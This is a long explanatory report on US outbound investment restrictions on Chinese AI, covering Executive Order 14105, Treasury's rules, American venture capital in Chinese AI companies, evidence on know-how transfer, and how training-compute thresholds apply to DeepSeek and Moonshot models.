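# Outbound investment restrictions on AI as a barrier to know-how transfer

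## What outbound investment restrictions are and why know-how is at issue

An outbound investment restriction is a rule that limits or monitors investments by a country's own investors in companies abroad. The United States has had one since 2 January 2025. It bars US persons from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced semiconductors, quantum technology or artificial intelligence (AI), and requires them to report certain others to the Department of the Treasury. The term "US person" covers citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under American law and anyone in the United States.

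Investment screening more often applies to foreign money coming into a country. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of government agencies, reviews some foreign purchases of American businesses. Lawyers have nicknamed the newer outbound program "reverse CFIUS", as in Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The nickname is imprecise because CFIUS examines deals one at a time, while officials planned from the start to have investors assess outbound deals themselves, as they explained in the Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023). An investor must decide whether a deal is banned, must be reported, or is neither.

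Members of Congress have worried since 2016 that American investment carries technology and know-how to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Early proposals for the 2018 law that strengthened CFIUS also covered American investment abroad. Lawmakers and officials weakened or dropped those parts, partly under pressure from business, and instead reformed export controls, which are the licensing rules for sending sensitive goods, software and technical information out of the country. In 2023 the government returned to the issue of investment, arguing that investors provide more than money.

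### How a venture investment works

A venture capital fund buys shares in young private companies, hoping that a few will become very valuable. Most of the money comes from limited partners, such as pension funds and wealthy individuals. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) describes the usual American arrangement, in which limited partners are passive investors with limited liability and the general partner runs the fund, commonly for ten years or more.

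The general partner chooses which companies to fund, and picks only a few. A survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms found that firms look at 200 companies a year on average and invest in four (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019, *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*). A company sells its new shares in rounds. One fund usually leads a round by negotiating the terms, and others join on those terms. When the company needs more money a year or two later, it holds a follow-on round, and the earlier backers often buy again to keep their share from shrinking. Funds set aside money for these rounds, usually two to three times the first investment, according to an undated University of Washington teaching slide, *Structure of “Traditional” VC Partnerships*.

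Some investors also get a seat on the board of directors, the small group that appoints the chief executive and approves large decisions. In *More than Money*, Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and Xuan (2019) found that firms investing in venture-backed companies in the United States and abroad get a board seat 43.9% of the time. The rate is 61.5% for lead investors and 35% for the rest. The median board has five members, so one seat gives an investor a good deal of influence.

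These parts of a deal differ a lot in how much know-how they can transfer. A limited partner contributes almost only money, since it may never speak to the company. Most of the advice comes through the board seat, because a director sees the company's plans and problems and has a duty to respond to them. A follow-on round provides more money and keeps an adviser interested for several more years.

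In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 87% of venture capitalists said they gave companies strategic guidance, 72% connected them with other investors and 69% with customers. Some 65% gave operational guidance, 58% helped to find board members and 46% helped to hire employees. They reported working with companies they had already backed for about 18 hours of a 55-hour week. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues found evidence beyond these self-reports that venture capitalists place managers from their own networks in their companies, and that successful, well-connected investors make most of these placements.

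Whether the help matters as much as the investors think is less certain. When asked what creates value in their business, 49% of the surveyed venture capitalists ranked picking the right companies first, and only 27% ranked what they did afterwards first. When they explained why particular companies had succeeded or failed, they cited the team and rarely mentioned themselves. Amornsiripanitch and colleagues add that they have no evidence on whether companies with a venture capitalist on the board perform better. The help recorded in the surveys is also commercial, covering strategy, contacts and recruitment. Neither study deals with AI developers in particular, and neither lists teaching engineers how to build the product as a form of help.

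### The theory in Executive Order 14105

On 9 August 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Federal Register, 2023). He declared a national emergency over the advance of "countries of concern" in technologies with military and intelligence uses. The annex listed only China, with Hong Kong and Macau. Biden directed Treasury to write regulations that ban the investments posing the most acute threat and require notification of others.

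The order's reasoning depends on what it calls intangible benefits, which often accompany American investments and help companies succeed. Biden listed five. "Enhanced standing and prominence" means reputation, since customers and recruits take an unknown start-up more seriously when a famous fund backs it. "Managerial assistance" is advice on running and growing a business. "Investment and talent networks" are the fund's contacts, including other financiers and people the company might hire. "Market access" means help reaching customers, for instance through an introduction to a large buyer. The last is "enhanced access to additional financing", because a second investor is easier to find once a respected first one has signed.

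The list covers more than know-how. Its last item is more money at a later date, and standing is valuable largely because it attracts money and staff. The list does not name technical instruction. Talent networks come closest, since an engineer who joins through an investor's introduction brings their knowledge with them.

Officials put the theory more bluntly when they briefed reporters on the day of the signing. A reporter asked why it should matter whether a Chinese company was privately held or publicly traded, if the goal was to stop Americans from funding it. According to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing Executive Order* (2023), an unnamed senior official replied that China "doesn't need our money". It exports more capital than it imports. The official said China lacked know-how, which tended to come with specific kinds of investment.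 Venture capital and private equity firms introduce a company's people to experts and connect their portfolio companies with one another. Somebody who buys shares on the Chinese stock market usually does neither, so officials planned to exempt publicly traded securities.

One step in this argument is weak, because a country can have surplus capital while a particular laboratory there struggles to raise any. Surplus savings may go into foreign bonds or property and never reach a risky start-up. The official offered no evidence on the call about whether Chinese AI developers were short of money.

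Washington has not relied on the know-how theory alone either. In the America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025), the Trump administration kept the phrase "intangible benefits" but complained in the same passage about Chinese companies that sell securities on public exchanges and lobby to get into American index funds. The 2023 officials had wanted to leave those passive channels alone. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, went further in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), saying that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Exempting listed shares would leave a gap in the restrictions if the danger is money, but would do little harm if the danger is know-how.

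### Money, managerial know-how and technical know-how

"Know-how" on the press call covered two things that are better kept apart, and money makes a third.

Money pays for chips, electricity and salaries. A dollar from California buys the same computing time as a dollar from Shanghai or Abu Dhabi.

Managerial know-how is knowledge of how to hire, scale and sell. It includes knowing when to open a second office, what to pay a head of research and how to price a product for foreign customers. An investor who has watched dozens of start-ups grow has a lot of this knowledge.

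An AI developer's technical know-how is its knowledge of how to train and run models. This includes how to select and mix training data, how to keep a training run going for weeks on thousands of chips when some of them fail, and how to serve millions of users cheaply. Engineers write some of it up in papers and learn the rest by working next to people who have done it before. Most venture capitalists have never trained a large model, so they can help a company acquire this know-how only indirectly, by introducing it to someone who has.

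The case for expecting an investment to transfer technical know-how is much stronger for a joint venture or research centre than for a minority stake held by a fund. In a joint venture or research centre, an American company's own engineers may work alongside Chinese colleagues every day. American companies have set up both in China, the Congressional Research Service notes, and Beijing has often made technology transfer a condition of selling there.

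### What export controls already reach

One official on the 2023 call said the new program was needed because existing export controls covered goods, software and technology, but not investments that help another country develop its own. *A New National Security Instrument*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the same gap.

Export controls cover technical know-how as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations, quoted in *Technology Definitions* by DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security agency, define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. That information can take any form, including speech, so an American could break the law by telling a Chinese engineer how to make a controlled chip.

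But the controls apply only to technology that is "required" for items on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of sensitive products. The University of Washington's *General Technology Note* reproduces this wording. The controls usually don't cover an investor's advice, because a company doesn't need an introduction to a bank or an opinion on a candidate for finance director to produce a listed item. Managerial know-how can therefore be shared freely unless another law restricts it.

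Knowledge of how to train AI models does not fit neatly into either category. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which included what would have been the first export control on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. The investment writer Michael Gayed reported the rule's formal repeal on 2 December 2026 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. In any case, weights are a finished product, and a company could obtain them and still not know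 how to train the next model.

The newest export rule also concerns hardware. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, and the same rule tightens controls on chip design, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule governs who may use the chips, wherever they are, but not what an American director may say at a board meeting in Beijing. However, the 2018 export control law lets the president regulate "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons", in GAO's summary, so Washington has at least some power to restrict help directly, even when no export or investment is involved.

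An outbound investment restriction applies to the transaction and leaves the advice that may come with it unregulated. A fund that may not buy shares will not get a board seat, and the hope is that without the seat it will not give the advice. Someone who gives the same advice without taking a stake has made no investment, so the restriction does not apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2025 rule exempts equity compensation for employees, so it does not cover an American who works for a Chinese AI company and receives shares as pay.

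Two questions follow for any particular deal: did know-how move with the money, and would the restriction have stopped it?

The first question is hard to answer from public records. Companies announce how much they raised and from whom, but almost never what a partner told the founders afterwards, so the evidence tends to be indirect, such as a board seat, a senior hire from the fund's network, or a new customer abroad. The rule can fail on the second question even when the answer to the first is clearly yes. The deal may fall outside the rule's definitions, an investor from a country without such a rule may offer the same contacts, or the adviser may keep advising without owning shares.

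### Timeline

- 9 August 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14105, and Treasury opens a public consultation the same day.
- 2 January 2025: the Treasury regulations, 31 CFR Part 850, take effect. In about 21 months investors file roughly 100 notifications, by the count in the Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).
- 18 December 2025: President Donald Trump signs the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gives the program a basis in statute. Its provisions run for seven years.
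- 22 October 2026: Treasury proposes new regulations, Part 851, to replace the 2025 rule, with comments due by 7 December.
- 13 March 2027: the statutory deadline for a final rule, as given in Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*.

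## American venture capital in Chinese AI before the restrictions

The public record of American investment in Chinese AI before August 2023 comes mainly from Georgetown University researchers, who counted deals in a commercial database, and a House of Representatives committee, which obtained documents from five venture capital firms. The committee published its report six months after Biden signed the executive order, so its findings could influence only the regulations and the COINS Act that came later.

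### Counting the deals

In February 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown, published *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong. They used Crunchbase, a database of company funding, and found 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021. American investors took part in 401 of them, or 17%. These deals involved 167 American investors and 251 Chinese companies. About 91% were at venture capital stages, which include the small early rounds known as angel, pre-seed and seed. An investor's advice probably matters most in those early rounds, when founders have the least experience.

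The study's 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, which was 37% of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. The $40.2 billion includes money from every investor in those rounds, and Weinstein and Luong did not know how much of it came from Americans. If five funds each put $20 million into a company and only one fund is American, the total includes the whole $100 million, though only $20 million of it is American.

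CSET's total counts whole funding rounds, but KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, by a Nikkei Asia reporter, treats it as American money, stating that Americans had put over $40 billion into the 251 companies. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023), a think-tank commentary, reports that 243 American investors put $40.29 billion into 474 Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2023. That sum is so close to CSET's that it probably also counts whole rounds.

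Deals with American investors made up 17% of the total but raised 37% of the money, so Americans tended to be in the larger rounds. Perhaps their presence attracted other investors. Larger rounds may also have been more likely to include an American because they usually have more investors.

Chinese AI companies had plenty of other backers. No American took part in 83% of the deals, and in 92% of those the investors were all Chinese. Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies would find money anyway and that name recognition mattered more. CSET likewise warned of "tacit expertise" passing from American funders to the companies they backed, though the deal data cannot show whether this happened.

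The most active American firms were GGV Capital, a Californian firm, with 43 investments, Qualcomm Ventures with 13 and Intel Capital with 11. These counts come from the study, as reported by Reuters in *U.S. investors have plowed billions into China's AI sector, report shows*. CSET revised the study later that month after Qualcomm supplied new information, so Qualcomm's count may have changed.

### The House investigation

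In July 2023 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) opened an inquiry into GGV, Qualcomm Ventures, GSR Ventures and Walden International. It added Sequoia Capital in October, according to a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024). The firms handed over internal memos and lists of investments, and senior executives at several of them gave interviews.

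The House Select Committee on the CCP published its findings in *The CCP's Investors* in February 2024. The five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies that the Committee linked to the military, to human rights abuses or to China's effort to build its own chip industry. More than $1.9 billion of this went to companies that the Committee classed as AI companies. The table shows some of the AI investments listed in the report.

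| Company | Business | American-linked investor | Approximate sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin | Sequoia and Sequoia China | $1.4 billion |
| 4Paradigm | AI software, including decision software for the army | Sequoia China | $81 million |
| Intellifusion | Facial recognition | Walden | $66 million |
| Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity | Sequoia China | $48 million |
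| Moonshot AI | Large language models | Sequoia China | $30 million |
| Yitu | Facial recognition and AI chips | Sequoia China | $20 million |
| SenseTime | Facial recognition | Qualcomm Ventures | $19 million |
| Megvii | Facial recognition | GGV | $15–20 million |

ByteDance accounts for almost three quarters of the $1.9 billion. The remaining amount, about $500 million, went to some two dozen companies. Many of these are AI companies only in a loose sense, including the drone maker DJI, the genetics company BGI, two rocket companies and a maker of smart tractors. The Committee found only two investments in generative AI, which it listed separately. They were the $30 million for Moonshot and $2.2 million for Surreal, a maker of synthetic video that has since moved to Los Angeles and become HeyGen.

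The Committee also counted investments in yuan, which the firms made through separate Chinese funds. Sequoia said that its yuan funds had no American limited partners. Of the $81 million that went into 4Paradigm, about $76 million was in yuan, and about $5 million came from a dollar fund with American limited partners. The Committee argued for counting the yuan funds because they often shared general partners, contacts and a name with the dollar funds. That is reasonable if the concern is know-how, since a partner gives the same advice whichever fund pays. But including them makes the total too high as a measure of American money, and the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings on American Venture Capital* (2024) still called it "billions in U.S. investment". The Committee also had reason to think the total was too low, because it had looked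 at only five firms and some of them had handed over partial records.

Several firms replied that they had invested "during an era of optimism lasting about 15 years". Sequoia said American policy at the time had encouraged companies to invest in China. GGV defended its stake in Megvii, which the Commerce Department later put on the Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans may not freely supply. GGV said that American banks had been preparing Megvii for a stock market listing and that the prospectus described its technology as meant for civil purposes. The Committee pointed to GGV's own memo of November 2018, which repeatedly counted police use of the technology in Megvii's favour. GGV answered that it had not known of any abuse at the time. It has since struggled to sell the stake.

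Qualcomm Ventures said it had sold its shares in SenseTime by November 2022, after the U.S. government blacklisted SenseTime. GSR gave only a combined figure for some of its investments, citing Chinese data rules. In the replies the Committee printed, the firms defended their choice of companies, and none denied having helped those companies. Walden told the Committee that investors in very young companies are often expected to give advice as well as money.

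### Help beyond money

The Committee devoted a chapter to what it called intangible support, and much of the evidence came from the firms themselves. GGV listed among its 2014 achievements that it "makes intros for China internet giants looking to the US". A company it backed said that GGV's American partners took Chinese start-ups to Silicon Valley and introduced them to people there. GGV also ran a finance course with Tsinghua University for companies in its network, and had a team to help with recruiting, marketing and business development. Walden said it often helped companies find staff and other investors. A GGV partner described himself as "a part time therapist" who talked founders through decisions such as lay-offs.

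Some of the help was political. After the American government began to investigate TikTok in 2020, the Sequoia partner Doug Leone reportedly pressed officials to find a way for it to keep operating in the United States. This was help with market access in the executive order's sense, and a Chinese state fund could hardly have given ByteDance the same help.

Board seats connect this general evidence to particular AI companies. Neil Shen, who ran Sequoia China, sat on ByteDance's board and, until 2020, on Qihoo 360's. GSR held seats at Moqi, which makes fingerprint scanners, and Black Lake, which makes factory software. GGV had a seat at Musical.ly, a video app, and its lead partner there supported the company's 2017 sale to ByteDance, which merged the app into TikTok.

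The Committee did not report what any of these directors told the companies, so the seats are evidence only of an opportunity to advise. Most of the other statements describe what a firm did for its companies in general, and some come from its marketing. Venture firms have a reason to exaggerate their usefulness, because they compete for the best start-ups. Even so, the statements match what American venture capitalists told Gompers and colleagues about their work, and the same firms probably did not behave very differently in China.

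The evidence on reputation is more specific. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) describes an investment by Intel Capital in an AI chip company called Easy Tech. Luong, who co-wrote the CSET study, said that the investment raised the company's profile and that a state-backed venture fund in Zhuhai then put in more money. If so, Intel Capital's name helped the company get Chinese public money. But this is a single case, and the Zhuhai fund might have invested anyway.

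### Picking winners or making them

The Committee asked in its summary whether China could have built world-class AI and chip industries without American investment, but did not answer. *Outbound Investment Controls* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), an interview published a week after the executive order, says "the key question" is how indispensable American venture capital was to Chinese firms.

If companies with famous backers do better than others, it is hard to tell whether the backers helped them or simply recognised them early. The House documents contain signs of the second explanation. When Qualcomm Ventures invested in SenseTime in 2017 and 2018, it noted in its own slides that the company already supplied seven of the ten largest builders of surveillance systems. Some firms cited actual or expected support from the Chinese government in their memos as a reason to invest. A company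 with large customers and government support might well have prospered without an American shareholder.

Comparing funded companies with similar unfunded ones does not show whether venture investors improve companies or just pick better ones, because the investor may have seen strengths that the researcher cannot, as the Tuck School of Business' *Flying High* explains. *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, 2014) instead studied companies that already had a venture investor when a new airline route shortened the investor's journey. The investor had picked the company before the route existed, so better picking could not explain any later improvement. The study also controlled for local economic changes, because a booming city might attract both new flights and new inventions.

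After travel times fell, the companies produced more patents, each patent received more citations, and the companies became more likely to go public or be acquired. The effect was concentrated among lead investors, who are the most likely to hold a board seat. In a later version, Bernstein and colleagues reported that almost 90% of the venture capitalists surveyed said direct flights increased their contact with the companies they had backed.

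This is good evidence that an investor's involvement can make a company more inventive, but it does not show that the investors taught anyone how to invent. Bernstein and colleagues interpret the result as an effect of monitoring, since investors who visit more often can watch managers more closely and step in sooner. For example, a company might file more patents because a director insisted on replacing a weak head of research. The investor would then have contributed managerial know-how that produced a technical result, which is enough to support the executive order's theory.

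The airline study covered American companies, however, and distance mattered differently in China. Sequoia set up its Chinese business with local leaders in 2005. By 2014, roughly half of GGV's partners reportedly lived in China, and one of its managing partners said that people there considered it a local firm. The partners who visited Beijing start-ups every week had often built their careers in China. Much of the know-how they passed on was therefore already in the country, and would have stayed there if the American firm had left. The American firm mainly contributed its contacts abroad, its famous name and its methods.

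### Evidence from investments across borders

Research on foreign venture capital in China is weaker. *The venture capital lifecycle*, a study of deals in the TechCrunch database, found that foreign investors tended to lead the Chinese market and to invest alongside local partners, and concluded that this helped knowledge spread. It used linear regression, which can show correlation but cannot easily separate cause from selection. Joint investments also show only that local partners had an opportunity to learn.

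In a thesis on cross-border venture capital in many countries, Zhao found that companies gained patents and citations after a foreign investor backed them. Social ties between the investor's country and the company's helped knowledge flow but made a profitable sale or listing less likely. Zhao used statistical methods to correct for investors choosing which companies to back. But Zhao measured social ties by Facebook friendships, and China blocks Facebook, so the findings on social ties are of little use for Chinese companies.

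If foreign investors taught anything in China, it was most likely venture investing itself. The House Committee quoted the researcher Anton Malkin, who found that the Chinese venture industry grew on a foundation of foreign funds until about 2014. Chinese partners learned how to choose start-ups, write contracts and raise funds, and many could go on doing so without an American firm. The Committee conceded that, after decades of investment, "this bell cannot be unrung." The restrictions that began in 2025 came too late to withhold this kind of know-how, and could at most limit newer contacts and the continued use of an American firm's name.

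Luong thought the contacts still mattered. She told the commission that if American firms stopped investing, Chinese venture capitalists would lose access to the Americans' expertise and networks, and Chinese AI companies might find it harder to fund prototypes. She considered state money an imperfect substitute. Government guidance funds, which use public money to draw private investors into favoured industries, suffered from waste and corruption, and their fundraising fell by 35% in 2022.

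### What American investors learned about China

Knowledge also flows from companies to their investors. Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* measures this using patents that foreign start-ups already held when an American venture fund first invested in them. Because the inventions were finished, the investment could not have improved them and could only have made Americans more aware of them.

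Qiu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group after an event with the change in a similar group that did not experience it. After the first American deal, American organisations became 18% more likely to cite the start-up's existing patents, while citations from other countries did not change. The increase was concentrated among American start-ups closely connected to the investor through earlier joint deals, and nearby companies showed no increase. It is therefore hard to attribute the effect to the start-up simply becoming better known.

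*Fencing off Silicon Valley* (Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, 2020) examines foreign companies' investments in American start-ups. The start-ups get money for technologies they might not otherwise have been able to pursue, while knowledge leaks to the foreign investor. American officials have long worried about such leaks to Chinese investors, but the same mechanism works in America's favour when an American investor funds a Chinese start-up.

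Neither study gives a figure for Chinese AI, and patents are a poor measure of knowledge transfer in this field because much of the knowledge needed to train a model never appears in a patent. Still, Qiu's result is better measured than any available evidence on know-how moving from American investors to Chinese AI companies. A policymaker who believes that investors provide advice and contacts along with money should also expect some knowledge to flow back to them through the investment.

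The government could use some of what investors learned. GGV's memos recorded the growth of Megvii's business with the police, and Walden's listed Intellifusion's expansion into Xinjiang as an advantage. The Committee could obtain these memos because the firms were American, whereas it could not have demanded them from a fund in Shanghai. But access was already shrinking. One firm said its staff in China were "scared to death" of providing even basic information, and another said Beijing was pressing venture firms not to cooperate.

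In 2023, CSET recommended that Washington start with a pilot programme to collect data on American investments in China, because the government could not yet monitor them. The notification requirement in the 2025 rule provides some of this data. When the Treasury proposed the rule in July 2024, officials said that notifications would give the government a better view of deals and help it shape later policy. They assumed up to 212 potentially covered deals a year in AI, chips and quantum technology. Investors have filed far fewer notifications, although officials deliberately set 212 as an upper limit, and some of the missing deals were presumably banned or never attempted.

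When the government prohibits an investment, it gets no report from the investor about the Chinese company. It loses this information first about the companies that officials consider most dangerous, which are the ones they would most like to know about. How much Washington has lost is unclear, because before 2025 investors did not have to share what they saw, and the Committee's inquiry came years after many of the deals.

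### Management advice and technical instruction

There is strong evidence that American venture firms gave managerial know-how to Chinese technology companies. The firms acknowledged it, the companies they backed valued it, and venture capitalists everywhere provide such help. It is far less certain whether the help made Chinese AI developers much better, because the most convincing study of cause and effect is about American companies, and the evidence from China consists of correlations and individual cases. The help probably had some commercial value, particularly to companies expanding abroad, such as ByteDance.

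The evidence that technical know-how was transferred is thin, and the best of it concerns chips. Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, sat on the board of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from 2001 to 2018. He was also chief executive of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, so he knew the industry. But the advice he described giving AMEC, another Chinese chip company, was about planning, team building, partners and customers. Walden says in Chinese-language descriptions of its work that it "assists in technology transfer", but the Committee gave no example of a technique transferred this way.

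The Committee had no comparable case for AI models. The closest is Moonshot, which trains large language models and which Sequoia China backed in the year it was founded. According to a news report that the Committee quoted, core members of Moonshot's founding team had worked on Google's Gemini and Bard and on several Chinese models. They already knew how to train a model when Sequoia China invested, so a ban on the deal might have deprived them of $30 million and a well-known backer, but not of that knowledge.

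## The compute thresholds applied to DeepSeek and other Chinese models

Under the 2025 rule, an American investor must find out what a Chinese AI company builds before investing in it. The rule applies if the company develops a system meant for certain uses, or one that took a lot of computation to train. One such system is enough to bring the whole company under the rule, even if its other products are harmless.

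### The tests for AI systems

The table lists the tests in the final rule, which the Department of the Treasury published in November 2024. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and 10²³ is a one followed by 23 zeros.

| What the Chinese company develops | Result for the American investor |
|---|---|
| A system designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one the company intends for such use | Ban |
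| A system that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Ban |
| A system that took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Ban |
| Any other system designed for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Notice |
| A system the company intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) or the control of robots | Notice |
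| A system that took more than 10²³ operations to train | Notice |

The line between banned and notifiable investments is hard to draw for military systems. Investment in a system designed partly for military use requires only notice, but the ban also covers any system the company intends for military use, and a company that designs a system for military use usually intends that use. Commenters told Treasury that investors would struggle with this distinction. Officials kept the wording and suggested looking at the developer's funding, customers, training data and test results. They conceded that a young start-up's design intent may not be easy to establish.

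The ban is wider for companies on certain government blacklists. Americans may not invest in a company on the Entity List if it develops a system that would normally only require them to notify the government. This applies to Megvii, a facial recognition company, so the amount of computation used to train its models hardly matters.

Treasury narrowed the use tests slightly after the public consultation. Commenters feared that the draft would treat any commercial product with image recognition or location tracking as a surveillance system, so Treasury reworded the passage to make these features only examples. It refused to exempt medical robots and cars because it wanted to know about investments in technology with both civilian and military uses. It did add an exemption for companies that fine-tune (further train) someone else's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial use. The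 exemption excludes military, intelligence and surveillance work, as well as most of the uses that require notice.

### How Treasury chose the numbers

In its mid-2024 proposal, Treasury offered three compute thresholds for notice (10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵) and three for the ban (10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶). For models trained mainly on biological data, it offered 10²³ and 10²⁴. According to the law firm WilmerHale's comparison of the proposed and final rules, Treasury chose the strictest option for notice (10²³), the middle one for the ban (10²⁵) and the looser one for biological models (10²⁴).

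To set the notification threshold, officials looked at how many publicly known Chinese models each of three options would cover. They chose 10²³ operations because it covered the lower end of the large models released by then. No commenter had stated a preference among the three.

The threshold for the ban was more contentious. Several commenters asked for 10²⁶, arguing that it would better target the systems that pose acute threats and would match President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already reached 10²⁵. The Department of the Treasury replied that it had considered the number and origin of existing models at each level, along with how computing power was likely to grow. It added that the thresholds it chose covered a number of models from China, so it evidently wanted the ban to apply to some existing models.

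Treasury chose to ban investments in biological models at a training compute threshold of 10²⁴ operations, which one commenter had supported. Another had wanted to require only notification, arguing that the link between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive.

The rule requires officials to review periodically whether the compute thresholds are still appropriate. They said they did not expect to apply a new threshold to investments already made. Treasury's 2026 proposal would remove the thresholds.

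### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish a total number of operations, but outsiders can often estimate it from two figures that they do publish. One is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a short piece of text, often part of a word. The other is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers, mostly weights, inside the model. For each token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and then about four more operations to work out how to adjust it. That makes six:

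*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

The words "used per token" matter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which means that only a small part of the model works on any given token. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, described one in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

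*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

This is 33 times the notice threshold and a third of the ban threshold. An investor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would get about 6 × 10²⁵ operations and conclude that the deal was illegal.

DeepSeek also reported that pretraining, the main training run, used 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, or about 54 days. At the same speed, the cluster would have needed about 165 days and 8.1 million chip-hours to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁵. That would have cost about $16 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Reaching the notice threshold would have taken about 40 hours and cost roughly $160,000. These figures exclude salaries, earlier research and trial runs, so they are much lower than the cost of becoming able to train such a model.

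A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they achieve. *Thomson* (2026) uses the European Union's version of this method for the model family of the same name. It puts utilisation at about 85% in continued pretraining but 35% in one later stage, so applying the first figure to the later stage would overestimate its operations by a factor of more than two.

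Treasury counts every operation equally, including those on the short, less precise numbers that DeepSeek uses for much of its arithmetic because chips process them faster. When comparing DeepSeek's own models, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) counts an operation on 8-bit numbers as half of one on 16-bit numbers. A developer that switches to shorter numbers can do more operations with the same chips, so it reaches the legal threshold sooner.

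### The models of 2026

DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, and DeepSeek has since published the figures for several larger or more efficient models, including two in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The estimates below apply the formula to pretraining alone.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of ban threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
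| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 43% |

All four are far above the notice threshold, and none clearly passes the ban threshold of 10²⁵. V4-Pro would pass it with about 3% more compute than pretraining used, so whether it does depends on the later stages of training. For DeepSeek-V3, those stages (teaching the model to handle longer texts, then post-training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant) used 4.7% as many chip-hours as pretraining. The same proportion would put V4-Pro just past the ban threshold.

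That comparison is rough, because chips may do fewer operations per hour in the later stages. But DeepSeek gave V4 a much more elaborate post-training. It first trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them. Treasury did not specify whether the computation used to train the expert models counts. The formula also ignores attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another. Attention adds more operations when texts are long. V4-Pro has probably passed 10²⁵ operations, but an investor could not confirm this from the published figures.

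Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is more likely to have crossed the threshold. It reportedly uses about 65 billion parameters per token, so its training would reach 10²⁵ operations after roughly 26 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained each of its 2026 models in the table on at least 32 trillion. Unless Moonshot trained K3 on unusually little data, an American investment in the company would now be illegal under the compute test alone.

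When a developer publishes neither figure, estimates are much weaker. The research group Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵, partly by checking Chinese leaderboards for models that scored higher than ones known to be just below that threshold. When it could not calculate a language model's compute directly, it inferred the amount from the model's scores on standard tests. This works only if models with similar scores used similar amounts of compute, so it would overestimate the compute used by an unusually efficient developer. Epoch also warns in a comparison of Chinese and other models that its coverage of Chinese models may be worse, even after a special effort to find them.

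### What training compute misses

DeepSeek's models show how quickly better methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that, before post-training, V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and did 5–10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. By the formula, V4.1-Flash took less than half as much computation. DeepSeek credits the model's design and better training data. These are the developer's own evaluations, but even a smaller gain would be a problem for the rule, because a Chinese company could stay well below 10²⁵ and still match a model that had nearly reached it.

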